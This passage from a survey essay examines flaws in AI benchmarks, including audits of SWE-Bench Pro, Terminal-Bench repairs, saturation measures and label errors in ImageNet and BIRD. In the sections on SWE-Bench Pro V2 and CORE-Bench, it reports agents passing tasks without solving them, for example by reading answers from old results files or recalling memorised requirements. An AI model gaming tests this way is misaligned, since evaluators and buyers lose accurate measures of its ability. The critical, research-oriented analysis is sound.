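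On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but not all of this was progress in programming. The 23.3% matches a result for GPT-5 at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the same limit and 41.8% in the main results, which Deng and colleagues ran without the limit.

OpenAI then audited Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these in detail, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also independently reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation the company made five months earlier.

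Some of the faults were familiar, such as tests that enforced unstated details. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. OpenAI also reported tests that were too weak to reject incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1%.

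Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks without identifying the tasks it had judged broken. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. He also notes that companies now advertise scores on internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot audit.

### Repairing the replacement

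At least two teams have since tried to repair Pro. One released SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which revises 102 tasks that others had reported as faulty. The other, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes several rounds of work, which show that a single review finding no fault in a task can be weak evidence that the task is sound.

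In an early round, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised them and reran the audit until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Two new audits followed. In one, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and original fix. In the other, four combinations of models and software attempted every task, and a model judged whether a flaw in the task caused each failure. Together, the two audits flagged 200 tasks, of which the team eventually repaired 68 and discarded 89. The attempts exposed 39 suspicious tasks that comparing the documents had missed, because some flaws stay hidden until a strong agent solves the task sensibly and still fails the tests.

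Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags, about two hours per flagged task. When they repaired a task, the instructions had to state any behaviour that a hidden test checked, but not how the original programmer had achieved it. They discarded tasks whose tests were at fault, and didn't loosen tests to fit the instructions.

The team checked each rewritten instruction by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, write a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This helps catch missing requirements that someone who already knows the answer may overlook.

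One successful attempt is limited evidence, though. Suppose the tests still reject 30% of the correct solutions competent engineers might write. A single blind attempt would then pass 70% of the time, but five would all pass only 17% of the time. The method also can't reveal tests that are too weak, because a good solution passes those too.

One repaired task asks for a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of its folder, and the hidden test checks for "Sample" when the folder is called "Sample.app". No system had solved this task before. Once the instructions said to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems the team compared solved it.

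Dan and colleagues also changed how they run and grade agents, because some had passed tasks without solving them, a problem that had already affected the original SWE-bench. Pro Verified took similar precautions, and 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 results changed the other way. Faulty tests had mostly lowered scores and unearned passes had raised them, so the two faults partly cancelled out in the published figures.

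### Why 30% and 66% count different things

By the end, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the total, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%. The team counted each task once, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
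| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or environment can decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

OpenAI counted tasks that reviewers judged broken, and its four types of fault all concern the instructions or the tests. The 66% includes every task that the team removed or for which it changed at least one file. For 223 tasks, the team changed only files used for grading, for example to make the grader run the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. Such a change can prevent an occasional crash without altering most verdicts. The team only reworded another 15 tasks, without fixing any defect.

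The first three faults in the table are the closest to OpenAI's types. They account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the public set, which is near OpenAI's figure. But the two teams may have flagged different tasks, and nobody can compare them one by one without OpenAI's list.

### Whether the defects became rarer

The published estimates for the successive versions are hard to compare, because the people who made them used different methods.

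| Version | Counted by | What they counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | OpenAI | Any of three reviewers saw a serious problem | 68.3% |
| Verified | Brand and Denain | Invalid tasks, extrapolated from 40 reviews | 5–10% |
| Verified | OpenAI | Material faults among 138 often-failed tasks | at least 16.4% |
| Pro | OpenAI | Broken tasks among 286 suspicious ones | 27.4–34.1% |
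| Pro | Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

Filtering surely made Verified cleaner than the original, but it is less obvious that Pro was cleaner than Verified. A November 2026 study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), is more useful for that comparison because it applied one method to both. It looked for overspecified tests, which reject some correct solutions because they check details that the task leaves open. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the instructions and tests for each task and asked whether every correct fix that a competent developer might write would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. On tasks whose status they knew from earlier reviews and results, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

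The procedure flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. Pro thus seems to have had more of this fault than Verified, which it replaced, even though its makers had added lists of requirements to prevent it. The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks that they knew to be sound, so they couldn't measure how often the procedure raises false alarms there. But it caught only 78% of the known faulty tasks in Pro, compared with 97% of those from the original SWE-bench, so it may well have undercounted the faults in Pro.

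Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags on Verified by running code. They had Claude loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches from the 30 best systems on the public leaderboard that had failed the original tests. Under the looser tests, 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the originals are fair, so they also made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% passed under those. The difference suggests that strict tests had rejected many correct patches, although some of the 61% are probably wrong in ways the loosened tests no longer detect.

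If all those patches counted as correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change places on the leaderboard. Aggarwal and Hu also cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, that made the tests stricter. Its tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed, and all 30 systems changed places. Buyers who compared systems a few places apart on Verified were therefore relying partly on how its tests happened to be written.

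Unfair tests came back in Pro because Deng and colleagues changed the projects and the instructions but still took the tests from pull requests. OpenAI explains that programmers write those tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and not to define what any correct solution must do. The text Deng and colleagues added as a remedy also created a new fault by giving away part of the solution in 22 tasks. OpenAI now advises having experienced developers write new tasks specifically for testing models.

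Contamination also came back. OpenAI had recommended Pro partly because its own checks found less contamination there than in Verified. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch announcement from two months later, in April 2026, which reported a score on Pro with a note that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

V2 almost certainly has fewer defects than the version it repairs. The original fix for each of its 642 tasks passes the tests, an empty patch fails them, and at least one system has solved each task. But many tasks with overspecified tests would also pass these checks, because the original fix passes by construction and systems sometimes guess or remember the details that a test requires. On Verified, the 30 leading systems solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the others. Running the same two judges on V2 would be a cheap way to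 see how many overspecified tests are left.

### When the leaders all score 99%

On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing four, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, failing six. That difference is too small to show which is better. The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Cleaning the benchmark had revealed that the top systems could solve nearly all of its tasks, so it could no longer rank them.

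Dan and colleagues therefore marked 51 harder tasks as a separate Hard split, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of these 51 and Gemini solves 30. But the split doesn't reliably separate the top four systems, since each task is worth about two percentage points and a few lucky runs can change the order.

The 40-point gaps are also weak evidence of how far apart the systems are on ordinary work, because a task could enter the split only if at least two of five model families had failed it. Any test made up of tasks that models failed has this weakness. The team also edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks after choosing them, so some may have entered the split because they were unclear rather than difficult.

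Dan and colleagues give four reasons why V2 is still useful. The first is that saturation is itself a finding, because it means small gaps between the top models' scores are not differences in ability. The second is that most systems in use are not top models. Scores for cheaper, smaller and openly available models still span about ten points on the full set, so V2 can help a company choose among them.

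They also argue that clean tasks let people compare systems on more than the pass rate. The model Kimi K3, for instance, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one set of supporting software and 2.6 million with another, while its score hardly changed. Developers of coding agents can also use V2 as a regression suite.

These are good reasons to keep running V2, but none of them supports the broader claim people usually quote such scores to make, that a model is good at software engineering. The repairs may even have made the benchmark a worse measure of that ability. Stating every tested behaviour in the instructions makes the test fairer, but it also removes the work of finding out what is wanted, which takes up much of a programmer's time. Passing the tests also does not show that a project's maintainers would accept the patch.

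The 99.4% score may also reflect memory rather than skill. The public tasks and their solutions are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues say their precautions can't stop a model from remembering what it saw in training. The 858 secret tasks that Deng and colleagues set aside could help detect this, because a model that scored 99% on the public tasks and much lower on the secret ones would probably be relying on memory. But the secret tasks came from the same process as the 731 public ones, so someone would have to repair them first.

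## Audits and surveys of many benchmarks

SWE-bench has had far more scrutiny than most AI benchmarks, so its history can't show how common such faults are in others. Several teams have examined dozens or hundreds of benchmarks. They asked what evidence of validity their makers offered, how many tasks contain defects, and how many benchmarks still show differences between the best models.

### The evidence that benchmark papers offer

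Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then discarded papers that didn't introduce a benchmark of what language models can do, which left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and kept 445. For each paper, one specialist answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

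Most of the papers (78.2%) defined their construct. But nearly half of the definitions were of concepts researchers disagree about, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers offered a widely accepted definition.

Of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct. The standard for evidence was low, since they counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. About a third compared the benchmark with others that had a similar aim, and slightly fewer compared it with a more realistic setting.

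Only 16.0% reported the uncertainty of their scores or used a statistical test to compare models.

Benchmark makers' choice of tasks is another weak point. Only 17.1% picked any of their tasks at random from a defined set, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused at least some data from existing benchmarks, which can carry old defects into new tests.

These percentages are approximate. Two specialists independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including some that developers quote most often.

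A benchmark may be a good test even if the paper introducing it offers little evidence of that. In a worked example, Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid for grade-school maths, even though its makers had published no error analysis and models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They had doubts about interpreting the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

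### A model that checked 34,285 tasks

Papers rarely report whether individual tasks work, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). Some were benchmarks that at least two of five leading developers had cited when releasing a model. The rest came from the 2025 benchmark track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

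For each task, the auditing model read the instructions, the reference answer or tests, and any supporting files. It then judged whether most of five competent people in the field, given only the instructions, would produce work that the grader rejects. If so, the task had a defect. Difficulty alone did not count as a defect if the instructions were clear. The model classified a defect as major if no amount of expertise could make up for what the instructions left out, or if the tests checked something other than what the instructions asked for.

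The model flagged at least one major defect in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rates varied widely between fields.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks checked | Tasks with a major defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieval and search | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
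| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how complicated the environments and graders are. A maths problem usually has one numerical answer, and its defects are usually in the wording. Safety benchmarks often use a model with written criteria to grade long answers, and about half of their defects were in the grading.

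Many of the defects are concentrated in a few benchmarks, which the totals don't show. Three of the 17 medical benchmarks account for 47% of the medical tasks with major defects, and in one safety benchmark the auditing model flagged 115 of 116 tasks as defective. When nearly every task in a benchmark is flagged, the cause may be a single fault in a shared grader or template, which one repair might fix, or the model may have applied a standard that didn't fit the benchmark. Because the team usually checked no more than 200 or 500 tasks per benchmark, an obscure benchmark could also count as much toward the 25.7% as a famous one.

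### How far to trust the auditor

This kind of work has no answer key, so Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 of the major findings by hand. They judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. If 73% of all the major findings were fully correct, the share of tasks with a major defect would be closer to 19% than to 25.7%.

But all 56 findings in the human check came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them about medicine or safety. The model had found major defects in only 14% of tasks across the 11 of these benchmarks that appear in the detailed results. The human check therefore covered benchmarks where the model reported relatively few major defects, and it provides little evidence about the fields where the model reported the most.

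The model also missed many defects. It found major defects in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers found them in about 82 of the 138 they reviewed. It found them in 12% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Part of the gap may come from the model applying a stricter standard for major defects, since including its minor findings raises the figure for Pro to 31%. The overall rate of 25.7% could therefore be too high for some fields and too low for others.

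In a second mode, the auditing model also received the record of an agent's attempt at the task. It then found more major defects on nearly every benchmark where the team tried both modes, and on average only 53% of those defects had also been rated major without the record. The record of a failed attempt could bias the model towards finding fault with the task. Wang and colleagues found that the model also reported defects in many tasks that agents had passed, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. When they reviewed 25 of these findings from SWE-bench Verified, they judged 92% fully correct.

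### What expert reviewers overlook

Automated auditors are useful partly because they make different mistakes from people. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its makers and nine subject specialists had already reviewed in several rounds. The researchers gave language models each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment together, and asked them to find inconsistencies. The benchmark's makers later confirmed 12 defects, each in a different task.

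The instructions for one task specified a file of heart recordings to analyse, but the reference solution used a different file. Another task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures. The grader searched the list for "Foscarnet", a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Tu and colleagues suggest that people who have written one solution to a problem stop noticing the choices they made in it. Such faults are also hard to see in any one file. The instructions about drugs are fine by themselves and the grader runs without errors, so a reviewer has to compare the two to find the problem.

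Their second test used BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independent experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues, of which 21 were gaps or ambiguities in the instructions. Five language models together identified 20 of the 24 exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The audit cost less than $15, but it produced 383 findings for people to sort through.

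The team checked the findings that matched none of the experts' revisions and identified five further likely defects. In one case, the reference solution silently dropped two samples from the data. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not.

The overlap between two searches gives an estimate of how much both missed, a method ecologists use when they catch, mark and recapture animals. The experts found 24 issues, the models found 25 if the five extra ones are real, and both found 20 of the same issues. The estimated total is 24 × 25 / 20 = 30, one more than the 29 already known.

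The estimate that one defect was left is unreliable because it assumes that the two searches were independent and that either could have found any defect. The experts and the models were both largely looking for mismatches between a task's description and what its solution does. Both could miss a defect that shows up only when a capable agent attempts the task.

### Defects that weak agents never reach

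The clearest record of such defects comes from CORE-Bench, whose grader once rejected a correctly rounded answer. In its hardest version, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, checked its 45 tasks for faults once the best agents were near the maximum score. They found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks that an agent could pass by a shortcut, such as reading the answer in an old results file without running anything.

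Errors in a benchmark can stay hidden until a strong agent attempts the task. If a task's reference answer is wrong, a weak agent that can't install the software correctly scores 0, so nobody has a reason to look closer. A strong agent that installs everything and gets the correct number also scores 0, and only then is there a record of a correct answer marked wrong. Weak agents can also leave shortcuts undiscovered, because an agent that gives up early may never open the file that contains the answer.

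Nadgir and colleagues used language models to search the agents' logs for signs of such faults, and people then read the logs of every failed or suspicious task. For a companion set of tasks from other fields, such as physics and engineering, they began with 30 candidates, removed 12, edited 8 and added 6. After running 12 more agents on the resulting 24 tasks, they found further errors and removed another five tasks. They plan to update both sets as new faults appear.

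The number of known defects in a benchmark can therefore grow while the benchmark stays the same. A rising count doesn't show that revision is failing, and a count of zero may only mean that the agents tried so far haven't exposed any defects. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that repairs can also be incomplete, because closing one unintended way to pass a task can leave others open.

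The corrected CORE-Bench has 39 tasks. The best agent solves all of them and several others miss only one, so the corrected version can't rank the leading agents any better than the faulty one could. Even with sound tasks, scores depend heavily on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and 51% in CORE-Agent.

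### Measuring saturation

To find out how many benchmarks have reached this point, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, collected leaderboard scores for 60 text benchmarks. They gave each one a saturation index between 0 and 1, which they calculate in three steps:

- Take the gap between the best score and the fifth-best.
- Divide it by the standard error of that gap, an estimate of how far it could vary by chance with a different sample of questions.
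- Square the result, R, and compute e to the power of −R².

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger than that variation. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That figure depends on an unusual estimate of chance variation, which uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 88%. The formula treats it as a test with 100 questions, which makes the standard error 4.4 points and the index about 0.8. By the usual method, the standard error is 0.44 points, the gap is clearly real and the index is practically zero.

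When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual method, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 11 of the 60 stayed in the same band, out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated. It also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which the top five models all score about 40% can count as saturated.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those up to two years old, 43% were at 0.7 or above, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Age also complicates most of the other comparisons. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older. Akhtar and colleagues report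 that the advantage of expert writing persists at comparable ages, but with only 60 benchmarks split by both age and authorship, the evidence is only suggestive.

They also conclude that keeping test data private doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private data. If about half of all benchmarks saturate regardless of secrecy, there is a 7% chance that none of four would, so even if no private benchmark had saturated, that would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps. A private test will also still saturate if models really master the task.

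Sometimes the scoring rule causes the saturation. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored existing runs on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The top ten models were statistically tied when runs were graded only on whether they matched the median human contestant, but the contest score separated the models into three groups. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and the pass mark didn't show by how much. Rescoring this way requires tasks that produce a quantity, such as speed or contest points, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

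### Why a defect count doesn't measure validity

These surveys favour well-known benchmarks, and fame can raise or lower the number of defects found. Most benchmarks in the saturation survey had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and 40 of the 60 had documented problems such as contamination or wrong answers. Popular benchmarks attract more critics, who find more faults. However, the automated audit, which applied one procedure to every benchmark, found fewer major defects in the famous ones than in the rest.

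A low defect count also doesn't show whether a benchmark measures the intended skill. The automated audit found no major defects in 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. But Bean and colleagues consider calculator-free exams such as AIME a poor measure of skill at arithmetic with awkward numbers. The audit checked whether each grader matched its instructions, which could not have revealed this gap.

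Correcting a benchmark's defects does not necessarily produce a better ranking. Dong and colleagues took the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified and applied the stricter tests from SWE-ABS, which rejected 17.7% of the median system's passing patches. This reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied, but deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8. The differences between neighbours had been noise, so the new order was no more trustworthy than the old one.

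The correction did help detect larger differences between systems. Before it, 23 of the 30 systems were statistically tied with the leader, and afterwards only five systems formed the top group. Some of that change may be wrong, since stricter tests can also reject correct patches. A buyer could reasonably use the corrected results to draw up a shortlist, but not to choose between two systems ranked next to each other.

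## Comparisons of benchmarks before and after revision

Researchers can judge a revision more directly by running the same systems on the old and new versions. If the ranking changes by more than chance would explain, at least one version is a poor measure of the ability both are meant to test. To find out which, researchers need an independent measure of how well the systems perform outside the benchmark. Many studies compare rankings, but very few check which version better predicts that performance.

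### A second test for ImageNet

The ImageNet benchmark tests how well models sort photos into 1,000 categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same test photos for almost ten years. If a team tries 100 settings and keeps the one with the best test score, part of its advantage is luck with those photos. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a decade of progress had come from such luck. The researchers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using the same website and photos from a similar period, and ran old and new models on 10,000 fresh images. They did the same with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

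Scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The previous leader on ImageNet came third, though its score and the new leader's both round to 72.2%.

Newer models' lead over older ones grew on photos that nobody had tuned for. If tuning had produced the progress, they would have lost much of that lead. The best ImageNet model beat AlexNet, a much older one, by 26.4 points on the old photos and 28.2 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Tuning may still have inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which this comparison can't detect.

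Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder. They had asked at least ten crowd workers whether each photo showed its category. They built three test sets that differed in how often workers had accepted the photos, all drawn from the same pool. Average scores differed by 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets, even though all three had correct labels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the difference in difficulty to new photos that looked clear only because the few workers who saw them happened to agree. In the paper's analogy, some coins are fair and others always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the trick coins, but half of their next flips will be tails. When 40 workers judged each photo, they accepted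 the original photos 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. After correction for this bias, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

A formula from Recht and colleagues shows how harder photos can lower every score without changing the classifiers' ranking. Suppose each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photos follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With μ = 1 and σ = 1, classifiers with skills of 2 and 1.5 score 76% and 64%. If μ rises to 1.5, they score 64% and 50%, and the better classifier's lead grows from 12 points to 14.

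The formula assumes that the same photos are hard for all classifiers. A fault that lowers one classifier's score more than another's breaks this assumption and can change their ranking.

The ImageNet result is reassuring about tuning but is weak evidence about contamination, since these classifiers learned from a fixed set of training photos and not from the public web. Because the new test was built the same way as the old one, the agreement between them is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability than to validity. A classifier that leads on both tests could still do badly on photos from a security camera.

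### Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks, such as setting up a web server, that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. Each task has instructions, a software environment, a reference solution, tests, and limits on time and computing resources. Before the release of version 2.0, people and language models reviewed its 89 tasks, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Within months, more than 50 fault reports from users were open.

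Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, combined these reports with records of earlier attempts and audits by AI agents, and left the final decisions to people. They found that 28 tasks, or 31%, needed repair. Some had more than one type of fault:

- In 16 of the 28 (57%), the instructions and tests disagreed. In one task about speeding up a database query, the tests required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
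- Twelve (43%) had suffered from task drift, in which a sound task breaks because something outside the benchmark changes.
- Eight (29%) had environment problems, such as too little memory or time for a correct solution to run reliably.

The team released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1 and ran 19 agents on both versions. Buchanan and colleagues report that accuracy rose by over 10 points, but that figure applies only to the largest gains, which reached 12 points. A line fitted to all 19 agents' scores puts the new score at 1.04 times the old one plus 2.1 points, so an agent that scored 50% on the old version would typically score about 54% on the new one. The pass rates for individual tasks also imply an average gain of about four points over the whole benchmark.

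Five tasks account for 63% of all the movement in pass rates. Agents had passed each of them at most 15% of the time before the revision, and passed each more than 50% of the time after it. In one, which asks for a program that works in both C and Python, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. Agents had often been writing correct solutions that the old tests rejected.

Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 repaired tasks, mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, occurred because a broken environment had left the old tests with nothing to compare answers against, so they accepted wrong ones.

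The ranking stayed much the same. No agent moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, where 1 means identical order. For 19 agents, this is equivalent to each moving about 1.6 places. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were hard, and correcting a hard task's tests doesn't help an agent that can't solve the task.

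The correlation of 0.958 is high partly because 61 of the 89 tasks were the same in both versions. The agents' scores also ranged from below 40% to much higher, and a change of a few points rarely reorders agents that are far apart. A buyer choosing between two similar agents would learn little from the correlation.

Chance also accounts for some of the small changes in score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that an agent's single-run score on SWE-bench Verified could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

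People can also repair the same fault in different ways. In an earlier revision of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AI company Z.ai resolved disagreements between instructions and tests by editing the instructions to state what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating the requirement can give away part of the answer. Both remove the disagreement, but the resulting tasks can differ in difficulty.

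### Tasks that break after release

In an invented example of task drift, an agent must analyse data with the latest version of a statistics package. The reference solution passes in March but crashes in June, when the package's maintainers rename a function it uses. If the tests also use the old name, no agent can pass. If they don't, the task now favours agents that read the new documentation over those that rely on memory.

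Language models are poor at spotting drift, perhaps because the task files can look sound. The cheaper models that Buchanan and colleagues used as auditors often flagged different tasks as having drifted. The team therefore reruns each reference solution. This catches drift that breaks the solution or its tests, but could miss a change that affects only a different correct approach.

The usual remedy is to freeze the version of every package and keep local copies of web pages. This makes results reproducible, but the task gradually becomes a test of working with old software. Maintainers who allow updates instead have to keep checking for new faults, even after a review finds none.

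Terminal-Bench's maintainers now revise the benchmark continuously and number its versions like software releases, so that users can see when a change makes scores incomparable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page now marks that version as archived, with a top score of 87.4% from September 2026. In version 4.0, according to Terminal-Bench's release notes, the team removed eight tasks and fixed another 19. Two of the eight had become so easy that all the latest models in the comparison solved them five times out of five.

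### How long an agent may work

A task with correct instructions and tests can still give a misleading result because of its time limit. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended when time ran out. The share varied with the software used to run the model, from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code.

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic agent software. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed. The gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to five, which suggests that most of Codex's advantage was speed.

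Whether this makes the original scores wrong depends on what people want to measure. A strict time limit may be appropriate for a programmer waiting for an answer, but a score that counts a slow success as a failure would mislead someone who leaves an agent working overnight. No single limit suits both users, so the repairs only ensured that the reference solution could finish with some time to spare.

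Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. That difference is larger than the typical score gain from repairing 28 tasks.

### When repairs change the order

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and agents A, B and C solve 80%, 70% and 60% of the rest. They score 64%, 56% and 48%. If the repaired tasks are as hard as the others, the scores rise to 80%, 70% and 60%, and the order stays the same. But if B has memorised the hidden requirements of half the impossible tasks and passes them, it starts with 66% and leads. After the repair it scores 70% and falls behind A. The share of faulty tasks is the same in both cases, but the faults favour one agent only in the second.

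In the simpler case, repairing a benchmark mainly prevents mistaken claims about progress. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which updates a benchmark of office tasks, ran the old model GPT-4 on both versions, and it scored 49% on the original and 57% on the corrected one. Anyone who compared GPT-4's 2024 score with a new model's score on the corrected version would have attributed those eight points to better AI.

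*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected a benchmark of data-pipeline tasks, which raised one agent's success rate on one stage from 22.7% to 32.5%. A second agent built on the same model had scored differently from the first before the corrections, but afterwards each solved 66 of the 203 items.

Repairs changed the agents' ranking much more on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn ordinary questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) corrected 48 of 100 randomly sampled questions and tested 16 agents on the original and corrected versions of the sample. An agent called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Others moved by as many as nine places, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32.

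The small sample can't explain most of the change in ranking, because rankings on the 100 uncorrected questions correlated at 0.85 with those on the full set of 1,534. The faults seem to have favoured some agents. The people who wrote the reference queries had often counted duplicates by mistake. One agent made the same mistake and lost credit for it after the correction, while CHESS had often been marked wrong for right answers. Still, with 16 agents, the true correlation between rankings before and after the correction could plausibly be from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the study shows that the ranking changed a lot but not exactly how much.

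Correcting many faults in a benchmark does not always change model rankings much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had got wrong. Of the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring models against the objects that people had found in each image changed the best model's accuracy by only one point, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

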